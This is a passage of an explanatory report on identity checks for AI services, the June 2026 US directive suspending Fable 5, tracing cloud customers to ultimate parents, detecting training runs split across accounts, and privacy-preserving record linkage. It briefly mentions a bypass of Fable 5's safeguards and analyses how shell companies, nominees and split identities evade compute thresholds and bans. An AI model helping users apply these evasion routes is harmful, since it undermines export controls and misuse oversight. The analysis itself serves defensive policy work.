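### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Neither company checks everyone. Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

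Persona holds the document images and selfies. Anthropic can view them through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but does not copy them. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that the data may include a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that a program can compare with those of other faces. Anthropic's privacy policy sets no specific retention period for any of this data, according to CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users*.

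OpenAI may ask to verify the business, the individual or both before it gives access to certain products or models, according to *API Organization Verification*. It may compare a business's details with official registration or tax records. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block people who try to verify more. This makes it harder for one person to unlock many accounts, but it limits only verified accounts, since people who fail the check keep the access they already had. OpenAI does not say in its instructions how long it keeps the data from the check.

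### People who cannot pass

Some people have no document that OpenAI or Anthropic accepts. Both companies refuse expired documents, student cards, temporary paper IDs and digital driving licences. OpenAI accepts documents only from countries and territories on its list, so someone from elsewhere may fail the check even with a valid passport. It also accepts residence permits and work authorisation cards, which should help some migrants. Anthropic's reasons for banning an account after a check include the user being under 18 and the account having been opened from an unsupported location.

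A user whom OpenAI rejects by mistake may have little recourse. The company's staff cannot override a result or explain a particular decision, and only some kinds of check allow a retry or an appeal. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its checks for Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users fewer refusals on cybersecurity tasks. It apologised, but it removed the affected users' access and made them apply again with no guarantee of approval.

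### Who uses the account after the check

Passing an identity check when an account opens is weak evidence of who sends its requests a month later. The owner may have sold the login, someone may have stolen it, or the account may belong to a proxy service. In a company, one employee may take the check for hundreds of colleagues. When OpenAI introduced its checks, Litan, an analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), pointed out that they verify the organisation and not each user.

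OpenAI tries to narrow the gap for Daybreak by requiring individual users to have a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy, so a thief who has only the password cannot log in. But the key proves only that someone has the device, and its owner can lend it.

Security keys also suit people better than programs. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* explains that requiring the key for every request would stop automated work until someone was there to use it. But if only the first request required it, a thief who later took over the session could use the account without the key. Forrester adds that the keys may be unavailable in some countries, which would exclude more people.

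OpenAI deals with part of the remaining uncertainty by contract. Its terms for approved cyber access require a customer to cover third parties' claims arising from prohibited use of the customer's credentials. This settles who pays, but it doesn't identify who used the credentials, so it won't help police find that person.

### The June 2026 directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, though Anthropic considered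 the bypass minor.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

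Nationality is harder to establish than location or identity because it is a legal status. Neither an internet address nor the name on a document reliably shows whether the order applies to the user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order's definition of foreign persons excludes lawful residents as well as citizens. In the underlying regulation, "lawful residents" means permanent residents. The order would therefore apply to an Indian engineer in California on a work visa, but not to a colleague in the same office who has the same kind of passport and a green card.

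The documents people usually show don't settle whether someone is a foreign person. As Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out, most states' driving licences do not show citizenship, and foreigners on visas can get them. A US passport proves citizenship, but many Americans don't have one. A foreign passport does not prove that its holder is a foreign person, because the holder may also be a US citizen or permanent resident. Even the government's SAVE tool has mistaken citizens for noncitizens.

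Anthropic would also have had to check people it never deals with. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the restriction could reach foreign employees and contractors who use a model through a company's internal tools or automated agents. A software firm might have one verified account with thousands of users behind it. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* observes that its customers might then have to base staff access to a tool on citizenship instead of job.

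The rule used earlier for bans helps explain why Anthropic suspended everyone. If Anthropic considered one illegal admission 1,000 times as bad as refusing one lawful user, it should have refused anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a foreign person. Without nationality data, it could place almost no users below that threshold.

On June 26 the government first relaxed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 by exempting a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For those customers, Anthropic only needed to know which organisation held the account.

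The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access returned the next day. Anthropic describes a new safety classifier and closer work with the government, but doesn't mention a new way to check nationality. It is also unclear whether the order was lawful. Mayer Brown notes that the department had consistently treated remote use of software as outside export controls, and a customer with employees in Canada sued.

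### Credentials that prove one fact

A digital credential could prove to a company that someone is a citizen or permanent resident without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks the person once and puts a signed statement on their phone. The phone can then show the company that the issuer has confirmed the person's status by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

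Such a proof would not stop one citizen from vouching for thousands of strangers' accounts, since the company could not tell that the proofs all came from one phone. A personhood credential addresses this by proving that the user is a distinct person. The issuer gives each person only one, containing a secret number, and the phone calculates a pseudonym for each company:

pseudonym = hash(secret, company name).

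A hash is a calculation that always gives the same result for the same input but is impractical to reverse. The user therefore has the same pseudonym every time they sign up with OpenAI and an unrelated one at Anthropic. If OpenAI bans the pseudonym, the user needs someone else's credential to return.

| What the user proves | Links two accounts at one company | Links accounts at different companies | Provides a name |
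|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, by document and selfie | Yes, if both are verified | Yes, if the companies share data | Yes, that of whoever took the check |
| Being a distinct person | Yes | No | No |
| One fact, such as citizenship | No | No | No |

A personhood credential can thus give evidence that one person controls two accounts without revealing who that person is. If credentials had been compulsory in the Tumbler Ridge case, both ChatGPT accounts would have shown the same pseudonym, and OpenAI could have refused the second when it was opened. But the search that actually found the second account started from a name, so a pseudonym would have been useless for it. AI companies also could not use pseudonyms to recognise each other's banned users, as they can with names and document numbers.

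Neither credential shows who is using the account, since people can lend or sell a phone just as they can a login. A company would also have to trust the issuer. Both Anthropic and OpenAI currently refuse digital driving licences, some of which can already prove a single fact, such as that the holder is over 21.

Whether an issuer can limit each person to one credential depends on how accurately it links its own records. If it served 100 million people and missed a duplicate application from one in every 10,000 of them, then 10,000 people would hold a second credential. People planning to evade a ban would have the most reason to seek one. In a false match, the issuer would mistake a new applicant for an existing holder and refuse them a first credential.

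## Linking cloud customers to their parent companies

Identity documents belong to people, but the largest buyers of computing power are companies. A company can stay below a legal threshold by dividing its purchases among accounts, providers and subsidiaries. To work out the company's total, a provider may need to know which customers have the same ultimate parent, the company at the top of a chain of ownership. Some rules require the provider to know only which customers have a parent in a restricted country.

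### From customer checks to export licences

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government make cloud providers check who their largest customers are, as banks do. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to exempt most customers, and adjust it as AI changed. Providers would keep records on customers above it and report any that looked high-risk. They argued that this would close a gap in export controls, since a company barred from buying advanced chips could still rent them. They also argued that it would be more flexible than controlling chip exports, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, but an exporter can't take back a chip.

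In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule. It would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department does not seem to have finalised the rule.

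The US Commerce Department has extended export controls to rented computing. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs those controls, decided in 2009 that they did not cover cloud computing and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chip sales, by contrast, have been subject to a licence requirement based on the buyer's headquarters, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces to November 2023. In May 2026 the department said it would enforce this requirement even when a Chinese company bought through an entity outside China, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026).

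A rule on chip sales to China, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), also covers remote users of the chips. Licence applications get case-by-case review only if these users go through customer checks, and the rule requires a list of those whose ultimate parent companies are in restricted countries.

### What the November 2026 rule adds up

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Below, "covered parent" means an ultimate parent headquartered in one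 of these places. The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is

trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s. TPP measures the chips' speed, not how much calculation a customer does with them. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount above which the 2023 executive order required developers to report a training run.

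Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would apparently stay below the threshold at every one, despite renting 7,000 in total. It is less clear whether the sites would become linked if the company connected them itself for one training run, but even then no single operator would see the total.

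The rule's introduction also leaves unclear whose computing power counts towards the total, since it refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If each entity has its own total, an operator has to work out which tenants belong to the same entity. If all tenants with a covered parent share one total, the operator only has to classify each tenant as covered or not, but ten unrelated Chinese start-ups could together exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves covered customers from the rest, which fits the second reading better.

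### What counts as knowledge

US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. The government can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. An operator therefore can't protect itself by refusing to check who owns its tenants. The bureau also expects data centres and exporters to check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in covered places, which is broader than asking where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

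The definition sets no numerical threshold for "high probability". If a linkage program estimated a 60% chance that a tenant has a covered parent, a lawyer would have to decide whether that was high enough. The estimate would also have to be accurate, which is hard to check when the true ownership is known for only a few tenants.

The rule considers what the exporter knows at the time of the sale, which depends on what the data centre knows about its own customers. The data centre's owner or operator needs a licence if, after the chips arrive, the data centre starts providing computing power above the threshold to covered companies, even if someone else bought the chips. Data centres that were already doing this when the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence. An operator that checks ownership only when a tenant signs up could fail to notice that it needs a licence after a Chinese company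 buys the tenant.

The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so a reseller's customers can count too. An operator would then need to know who those customers are, but it may have no records of them.

### Following a customer to its ultimate parent

To find a customer's parent company, the provider matches the customer to an entry in a company register, then follows ownership records upwards. Only the first step is record linkage in the usual sense, because a parent and its subsidiary are different organisations and may have different names, addresses and directors.

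A registration number makes the first step easy if the customer supplies the real one. But a group with subsidiaries in Singapore, Ireland and Delaware has at least three numbers from three registers. The Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code, works across countries, and its records can include an ultimate parent. Many companies don't have an identifier, and a company trying to hide its owner has little reason to get one.

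Without a number, the provider has to match names. Chinese companies register their names in Chinese characters and can choose quite different English names. Moonshot AI's Chinese name, for instance, is Yue Zhi Anmian, which means "the dark side of the moon". A program that compares spellings would treat the two names as unrelated. It can also wrongly match unrelated companies whose names differ by one letter. Words such as "Technology" and "Shenzhen" appear in so many company names that sharing them should add little weight to a match.

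The second step depends on what counts as ownership. Kharon, which sells data for such checks, explains how to calculate ownership under another US rule, the Affiliates Rule, which the government has suspended until January 10, 2027. The rule restricts exports to any company in which parties on certain US government lists together own at least 50%. Suppose listed companies A and B own 35% and 15% of company C, and C owns 50% of company D. Multiplying the stakes would give A and B only 25% of D. But the rule applies the 50% test separately at each level, so C is restricted because A and B together own half of it, and D is restricted because C owns half of it.

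A small error in a register can therefore change the result for a whole chain. If the register gave A's stake as 34%, C would be at 49%, and both C and D would appear unrestricted. Anthropic's terms use a slightly different test, which excludes companies that are more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions. A joint venture split exactly in half could therefore be restricted under the first test but not excluded under Anthropic's.

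Ownership can also differ from control. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* notes that the bureau treats a significant minority stake or overlapping board members as red flags that call for further checks. But a firm that sets up companies for clients may give thousands of them the same address and directors, so sharing these details can be as weak evidence of a link as sharing a mobile carrier's internet address. Kharon says sharing such a firm's address would not by itself bring a company under the Affiliates Rule.

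Nominees are harder to deal with. A nominee holds shares or a directorship on someone else's behalf, so a register can list the nominee as the owner and show no one further up the ownership chain. Even a perfect match to the register would then identify the wrong owner.

Companies can also create new subsidiaries faster than governments can list them. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) reports that this "whack-a-mole" problem was part of the bureau's reason for the Affiliates Rule. A banned user who keeps opening accounts poses a similar problem, except that a new company has genuine papers.

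Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company, which has little business of its own, for its proxy service. A check of the shell company's papers could confirm its name, address and registration number without revealing MiniMax. The provider could link the two through ownership records if they listed MiniMax, but would need other evidence if they listed a nominee. Request metadata, which Anthropic used to identify MiniMax, can show who controls an account regardless of who is listed as the company's owner. But this metadata comes from use of the account, so the provider usually gets it only after accepting the customer.

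Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, found corporate records that connect Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, to past Chinese state investment through a web of companies. A past investment is a reason to look further, but it doesn't establish who the ultimate parent is now. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, cites a CBS News report that Nvidia sells advanced chips to companies that appear American-owned but are Chinese-controlled.

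The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American ultimate parents if they meet reporting requirements. A false match to an American parent could therefore lead to chips being shipped without a required licence.

### How accurate are ownership links?

No published study seems to measure how often a cloud provider would correctly identify a customer's ultimate parent. Error rates from linking patient and census records are a poor substitute, because they measure mistakes about whether two records describe the same person, not whether one organisation owns another. The bureau warned in the Affiliates Rule of "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data in certain jurisdictions".

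A provider could run a test like the one the US Census Bureau used on verified Social Security numbers. It could take the lists of subsidiaries that many large companies publish, remove the parents' names, run its program on the subsidiaries, and count how many it traced to the right parent. The result would probably overstate the program's accuracy on shell companies, because a group that publishes its structure isn't hiding it. Cases where investigators had uncovered a hidden owner would be a harder test, but they would leave out the owners that nobody had found.

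Errors accumulate along the chain. Suppose a provider has to match a tenant to a register and then follow three ownership links, and each of the four steps has a 93% chance of being right if the earlier ones were. The chance of reaching the right parent is

0.93⁴ = 0.75.

A wrong link near the top of a chain also affects every company below it. If a program mistakenly puts a holding company with 40 subsidiaries under a Chinese parent, it gives all 40 the wrong ultimate parent, even if every other link is correct.

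### An example with ten tenants

Suppose ten tenants of one data centre each use 1.5 million units of TPP, or about 95 H100s. All ten belong to covered parents, and we assume the rule adds their use together. The true total is 15 million, well above the threshold. The operator links each tenant to its covered parent with a probability of 0.75, independently of the others.

Eight linked tenants would use exactly 12 million units, which does not exceed the threshold, so the operator has to link at least nine. The chance of that is

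10 × 0.75⁹ × 0.25 + 0.75¹⁰ = 24%.

A program with a recall of 75% for tenants would therefore detect the breach only about a quarter of the time. If the rule applied at 12 million as well as above it, eight tenants would be enough and the chance would be 53%.

| Chance of linking each tenant | Average detected total | Chance that the detected total exceeds 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11.25 million | 24% |
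| 85% | 12.75 million | 54% |
| 90% | 13.5 million | 74% |
| 95% | 14.25 million | 91% |

Whether the links are independent matters here, as it did for devices and surnames. If the ten tenants are subsidiaries of one holding company, the operator may find the holding company's parent and link all ten, or miss it and link none, so the chance of detecting the breach is 75%. An actor who wanted to avoid this would give each tenant a separate chain of owners.

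An operator that knew its recall was 0.75 could correct for the missing tenants by dividing the detected total by that figure. Seven linked tenants use 10.5 million units, which gives an estimate of 14 million. The estimate would exceed the threshold in 78% of cases. But a data centre with eight covered tenants, which is within the limit, would also get an estimate above 12 million 37% of the time. An estimate above the threshold could justify a closer look at ownership, but it is weak evidence of a breach. The correction also requires a recall figure that operators don't have for owners who hide.

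False matches can make a lawful data centre look the same as an unlawful one. Another data centre might have six covered tenants and 300 others, all the same size. If the operator finds 75% of the covered tenants and wrongly links 1% of the others, it will link an average of 4.5 tenants correctly and three by mistake. The average detected total is then 11.25 million, the same as in the original example, but the true total is only 9 million.

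Similar arithmetic applies to "knowledge". Suppose the operator doesn't know whether the ten tenants have covered parents and gives each an independent 75% chance. It then thinks each tenant is probably covered but the total probably isn't above the threshold, because the chance that nine or more are covered is again 24%. Whether the operator is aware of a "high probability" could depend on whether a court asked about the tenants or the total.

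A percentage threshold has the same weakness. Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud providers that 51% of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Suppose Nvidia counts revenue by the customer's ultimate parent, and a provider earns 60% of its revenue from customers with Chinese parents. If the provider identifies only three-quarters of that revenue as Chinese, it will report 45% from China and 55% from elsewhere, and pass.

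### Training runs divided among customers

A customer can also split a single piece of work between accounts. Banks use "structuring" to mean splitting a large payment into small ones to avoid a report, and *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) applies the term to AI training. A developer could train a model partway on one account and continue on another, or run parts of the training on several accounts at once. It could also disguise the training as other work, such as a weather simulation.

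Seferis and Fist argue that cloud providers could detect all three, given five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host the training of the most advanced models.
- Those providers record the chips, running time and network traffic of each job.
- They check who their customers are.
- They report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central body, using customer identifiers in place of legal names if privacy requires it.
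- Developers want to finish a model within about 18 months.

Their method first compares each job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with a threshold for each. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potential training. They suggest setting the operations threshold at 10²⁴, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in the 2023 executive order, so that parts of a divided run still attract attention. They argue that disguising a job shouldn't help much, because fake activity can add operations but can't reduce the number that training needs.

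In the second stage, the provider adds up one customer's suspected training jobs that follow one another, as well as those that run together and exchange a lot of data. If the total or the combined speed is above a second threshold, the provider flags the customer for inspection. It would catch a run of 10²⁶ operations divided into 20 equal jobs of 5 × 10²⁴, because their sum reaches the limit.

This argument is good when a customer uses one identity. Seferis and Fist haven't tested the method on real workloads, but adding up known jobs is simple, and they accept some unnecessary inspections to avoid missing a dangerous run.

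The argument is much weaker for a customer with several identities, because the second stage starts from a single customer identifier. If a developer divides the same run equally among ten identifiers, each has a total of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the limit. Seferis and Fist expect developers to use different accounts and providers, and rely on customer checks and shared reports to link the jobs. The only failure they identify is a future form of training in which the parts exchange almost no data. The method would also fail if the identifiers didn't match, which a developer could arrange with paperwork alone.

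Identifiers could fail to match even if every provider did its checks properly. If each provider numbers its own customers, one company will have a different number at each. Official registration numbers would solve that problem, but two subsidiaries of the same parent would still have different ones. The central body would need an identifier for the ultimate parent, and every provider would have to find the same parent. If each of the ten customers had an independent 75% chance of being linked correctly, the chance of linking all ten, and so recovering the full 10²⁶ operations, would be about 6%.

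Seferis and Fist also write that cloud providers are already required to verify customers' identities. For US providers and their foreign customers, this claim seems to describe the 2024 proposal better than current law. Billing details and internet addresses are easy to collect, but they don't reveal who owns a company.

A central body might do better to compare jobs before it tries to identify customers, because very large training jobs are rare. If providers reported 500 in a year, there would be 124,750 pairs to compare, and a run divided into ten jobs would account for 45 of them. The prior probability that two jobs picked at random came from that run would be about one in 2,800, compared with one in 100 million in the earlier example of two accounts, so much weaker evidence could support a link.

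Parts of a training run that work in parallel have to exchange updates, often at regular intervals, so some evidence of a link between them is hard to avoid. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut this traffic by a factor of about 500, but these used only four servers with eight chips each and models of at most a billion parameters. They expect the traffic from a much larger run to remain visible even after a thousandfold cut. Their method covers only traffic between one customer's jobs, but a central body could check for traffic between all large jobs, perhaps using encoded identifiers so that providers didn't have to show each other their customer lists.

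Jobs run one after another would be harder to link. The second job has to load the partly trained model from the first, but the developer can move the file through its own storage, so the providers may never see a direct transfer. Matching start and finish times would help only slightly, because unrelated developers also start new jobs when chips become free.

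## The privacy costs of linkage and the methods that reduce them

Linking files takes away some of people's privacy even when every link is correct, so health researchers and census offices have developed precautions over decades. One is to encode identifiers before comparing them. A central body that compares encoded customer identifiers would learn less about each customer than one that compares names.

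A linker has to hold data on everyone to find a few people. In the invented example above, the company searches 500 million live accounts for 2,000 returning users, so it processes the device, payment and address data of 250,000 customers for each returning user. Blocking reduces the number of comparisons but not the amount of data collected, because the company can't know in advance which customers will share a card with a banned user.

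Data collected for one purpose also tends to be used for others. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) recorded the web traffic of 20 AI chatbots and found that 17 sent information to at least one outside company. Fifteen sent conversation URLs or chat identifiers to advertising, analytics or social media services, and three sent readable snippets of prompts and replies to Microsoft's analytics tool. Some also exposed users' names or hashed email addresses. The study did not track what recipients did with the data, but a recipient with both an email hash and a chat identifier could connect the chat to a profile it already held.

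A new government can also use existing data for new purposes. *Information Leakage in Data Linkage* (Christen, Schnell and Vidanage, 2025) gives the example of Dutch official statistics during the Second World War.

### The IDScan breach

IDScan, a company in Louisiana, checks identity documents for car rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses. On September 1, 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a criminal service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada. IDScan later told the Illinois attorney general that intruders had access from April 1 to September 2, and estimated that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*).

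Nexus counted scans and IDScan estimated people, so both figures could be right if the average person had 10 to 12 scans on file. That average is plausible for regulars at a cannabis shop but seems high for people renting cars. IDScan had not seen all the stolen data and did not explain its estimate, so the true number of people may be well above 15 million.

The scans carried dates and times, so a file made to check licences also became a record of where people had been. KrebsOnSecurity searched Nexus for friends and relatives who had agreed to it, and found nine. All nine confirmed that they had been travelling on or very close to the date of their scan.

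The photographs may do more lasting harm. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera, told KrebsOnSecurity that the service endangered people who are fleeing domestic violence or in witness protection, because they cannot change their appearance enough to fool image-matching tools. Someone with an old photograph could search the scans for the same face and find their new name and address. Good scans also help thieves pass identity checks, so a breach at one verification company makes the checks at others less reliable.

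There are other cases like IDScan's. Discord, a chat service, said that photos of about 70,000 users' government documents may have been exposed. A vendor had used the photos to review appeals about age. According to Biometric Update, no age-check law anywhere requires companies to store such photos. Security Affairs' *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* describes a tally of 88 breaches and says governments have done no better. A 2026 breach at the French agency that issues identity documents affected 11.7 million people.

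Prompt deletion limits the damage from a breach, but an intruder who stays can also copy new documents as they arrive. Suppose a company checks a million people a month. If it keeps their documents for three years, it holds 36 million sets at any time, and if it deletes them after a month, it holds one million. An intruder who stays for five months, as IDScan's did, would copy 41 million sets in the first case and 6 million in the second.

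### Does monitoring deter lawful use?

People may avoid lawful activities if they think someone is watching, which researchers call a chilling effect. The best-known measurement, Penney's *Chilling Effects*, compared monthly traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The articles had more than 81 million views over 32 months.

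Summaries of the study disagree about the size of the drop. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) puts it at nearly 30%, while the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* reports a lasting drop of 20%. Traffic fell further for the topics that survey respondents considered most sensitive, which is evidence that surveillance was the cause. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The Boston Marathon bombing had drawn attention to terrorism that April, so part of the drop could have been traffic returning to normal.

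A randomised experiment avoids that problem. Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, followed 827 Swiss internet users for six weeks. At each of 19 prompts, they randomised whether a participant was exposed to an account of how companies or governments collect data. People felt less comfortable searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details when their exposure was higher than usual for them. But those with more exposure over the whole six weeks were not reliably less comfortable than those with less, so the effect may fade quickly. The experiment measured comfort, but people may keep doing things that make them uncomfortable.

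Festic and colleagues list earlier studies that found little or no change in how people behaved. In one, teaching 500 Austrian students about surveillance did not significantly change their behaviour. Another found little sign in seven million Facebook comments that a German law against online hate speech had led to self-censorship.

There is even less evidence about AI. In interviews for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), people with AI partners described feeling constantly monitored by moderators, and many were reluctant to give their real identity for an age check. No published study seems to have tested whether people ask an AI model fewer lawful questions once they know that the company links accounts. Even a small effect would matter in the invented case, where the company finds 1,600 returning users. If linkage discouraged one customer in 10,000 from asking about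 an illness or a legal problem, it would affect 50,000 people.

### What a link reveals by itself

A link can disclose a secret even if nobody reads the linked records. Christen and colleagues imagine an employment database that researchers link to a register of HIV patients. If the employment office learns which of its records matched, it learns who probably has HIV. If the database is instead linked to a list of taxpayers, the unmatched records point to people who may not have paid tax.

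Groups can suffer in the same way. In another of their examples, 2% of all employment records match the HIV register, but 25% of bartenders' records do. Someone who sees only occupations and match results could discriminate against bartenders without identifying anyone.

Linking AI accounts can reveal sensitive information even when the link is correct. A customer might use one account for work and another, under a different name, to ask about depression. Linking the two shows anyone who can see the link which employee has been asking about depression. If one company checks its customers against another's list of people banned for child sexual exploitation, a match amounts to an accusation against that customer.

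### How health and census bodies limit exposure

The usual safeguard in health research is to keep names apart from content. Christen and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which dates from 2002. Suppose researchers want to link hospital records to school results:

1. The hospital and the education department each send a linkage unit the names, birth dates and record numbers in their files, but no medical or school data.
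2. The linkage unit finds the matches, gives each matched pair a new number, and sends the numbers back.
3. The hospital and the department send the content of their matched records, labelled only with the new numbers, to a separate data merger.
4. The merger joins the records that have the same number and passes them to the researchers.

The linkage unit sees only the names, and the content goes to the merger without them. But in step 2 the hospital and the department both learn which of their records matched, and this is how the employment office could learn who has HIV. Both organisations can avoid this if they send the merger the content of all their records and the linkage unit tells it which ones to join. The merger then receives data on people whose records matched nothing, and the study's approval may not cover them. Christen and colleagues conclude that every current procedure can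 leak information to at least one party.

Some organisations separate the data less strictly. Harron and colleagues report that a research institute in Ontario receives fully identifiable records but lets only a few staff see all the data. A data centre in British Columbia separates names from content as soon as a file arrives, and the programmers who can see the names cannot see the content.

Researchers then work in a secure room or over a secure connection, and staff check whatever the researchers take out. A common rule blocks any table cell that describes fewer than five people. These controls are needed because removing names is not enough to protect privacy. Harron and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to make individual records fully anonymous while keeping them detailed enough for research.

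Separation makes errors harder to find, because a researcher who never sees names can't tell whether a surprising result comes from a false match. Harron and colleagues also note that a linker who can see the content can use it to judge whether records match, for instance by comparing diagnoses.

### What an AI company could copy

An AI company holds both identity data and conversations, so by default it supplies the data, links the records and merges the results itself. National statistical offices are sometimes in the same position, and according to Christen and colleagues they generally assign these roles to legally and organisationally separate units under extra supervision. An AI company could do something similar. One team would link accounts using payment cards, devices and IP addresses without seeing any conversations, and another would review conversations labelled only with a code.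 The company would connect identities to conversations only for accounts whose link had passed the threshold for some action.

This would protect people less than it does in health research, because conversations often contain names, and their topics and style can identify the writer. It would also give up the evidence that a banned user would find hardest to change, which is what they ask the AI to do. As a compromise, a program could compare the conversations and give the linkage team only a similarity score.

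Access controls and logs are easier to adopt. Christen and colleagues point out that staff may look people up out of boredom or curiosity, for example to find the prime minister's address or check on a former partner. Logging every search discourages this and makes it possible to investigate afterwards.

Having an outside company handle identity documents, as Anthropic does with Persona, keeps the documents separate from users' conversations with the AI. But a single breach of that outside company can expose the customers of many businesses. IDScan, for example, was performing more than 21 million identity checks a month at over 20,000 locations.

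Output checks suit health research because researchers never need to know who a patient is. They would also work for published statistics about misuse, but not for bans, because a company has to single out one customer to close an account.

The company can delete some of its data. It could soon discard detailed logs for customers who matched nothing, though it would then have less evidence if it later rebuilt its groups. It has to keep some information about banned users to recognise them. For a passport, it could keep an encoded version of the number instead of the photograph and face measurements.

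### Why plain hashing fails

The obvious way to encode a passport number or name is to hash it. Two companies could hash their customers' details with the same function, exchange the hashes and look for matches.

One problem with hashing names is that a single wrong letter loses the match. A hash function turns "smith" and "smyth" into two unrelated strings, so comparing them doesn't show that the names were similar.

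The other problem is that, although a hash is impractical to reverse directly, anyone can hash every possible input and see which result matches. A century has only 36,525 dates of birth. There are about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, the older and still common kind of internet address, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second would get through them in under five seconds. Combining fields doesn't help much, because 100,000 surnames and 36,525 dates make only 3.7 billion combinations. The hashed email addresses that some chatbots pass on have the same weakness, since any advertiser with its own list of addresses can hash the list and compare.

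Adding a secret key to the calculation stops outsiders from guessing, but the companies that share the key can still decode each other's lists.

### Bloom filters

Most practical systems for privacy-preserving record linkage handle misspellings by encoding small pieces of a name separately. With a blank at each end, "smith" splits into six letter pairs:

_s, sm, mi, it, th, h_

and "smyth" into

_s, sm, my, yt, th, h_.

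Four pairs are the same. The Dice similarity is twice the number of shared pairs divided by the total number in both names:

2 × 4 / (6 + 6) = 0.67.

A Bloom filter lets a linkage unit estimate this figure without seeing the letters. As *Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (2025) explains, the filter starts as a row of zeros. Several hash functions each turn a letter pair into a position in the row, and the program writes a 1 there. With 1,000 positions and ten hash functions, "smith" sets up to 60 positions to 1. The four pairs it shares with "smyth" set the same positions in both filters, so the linkage unit can estimate the Dice similarity by comparing the positions of the 1s.

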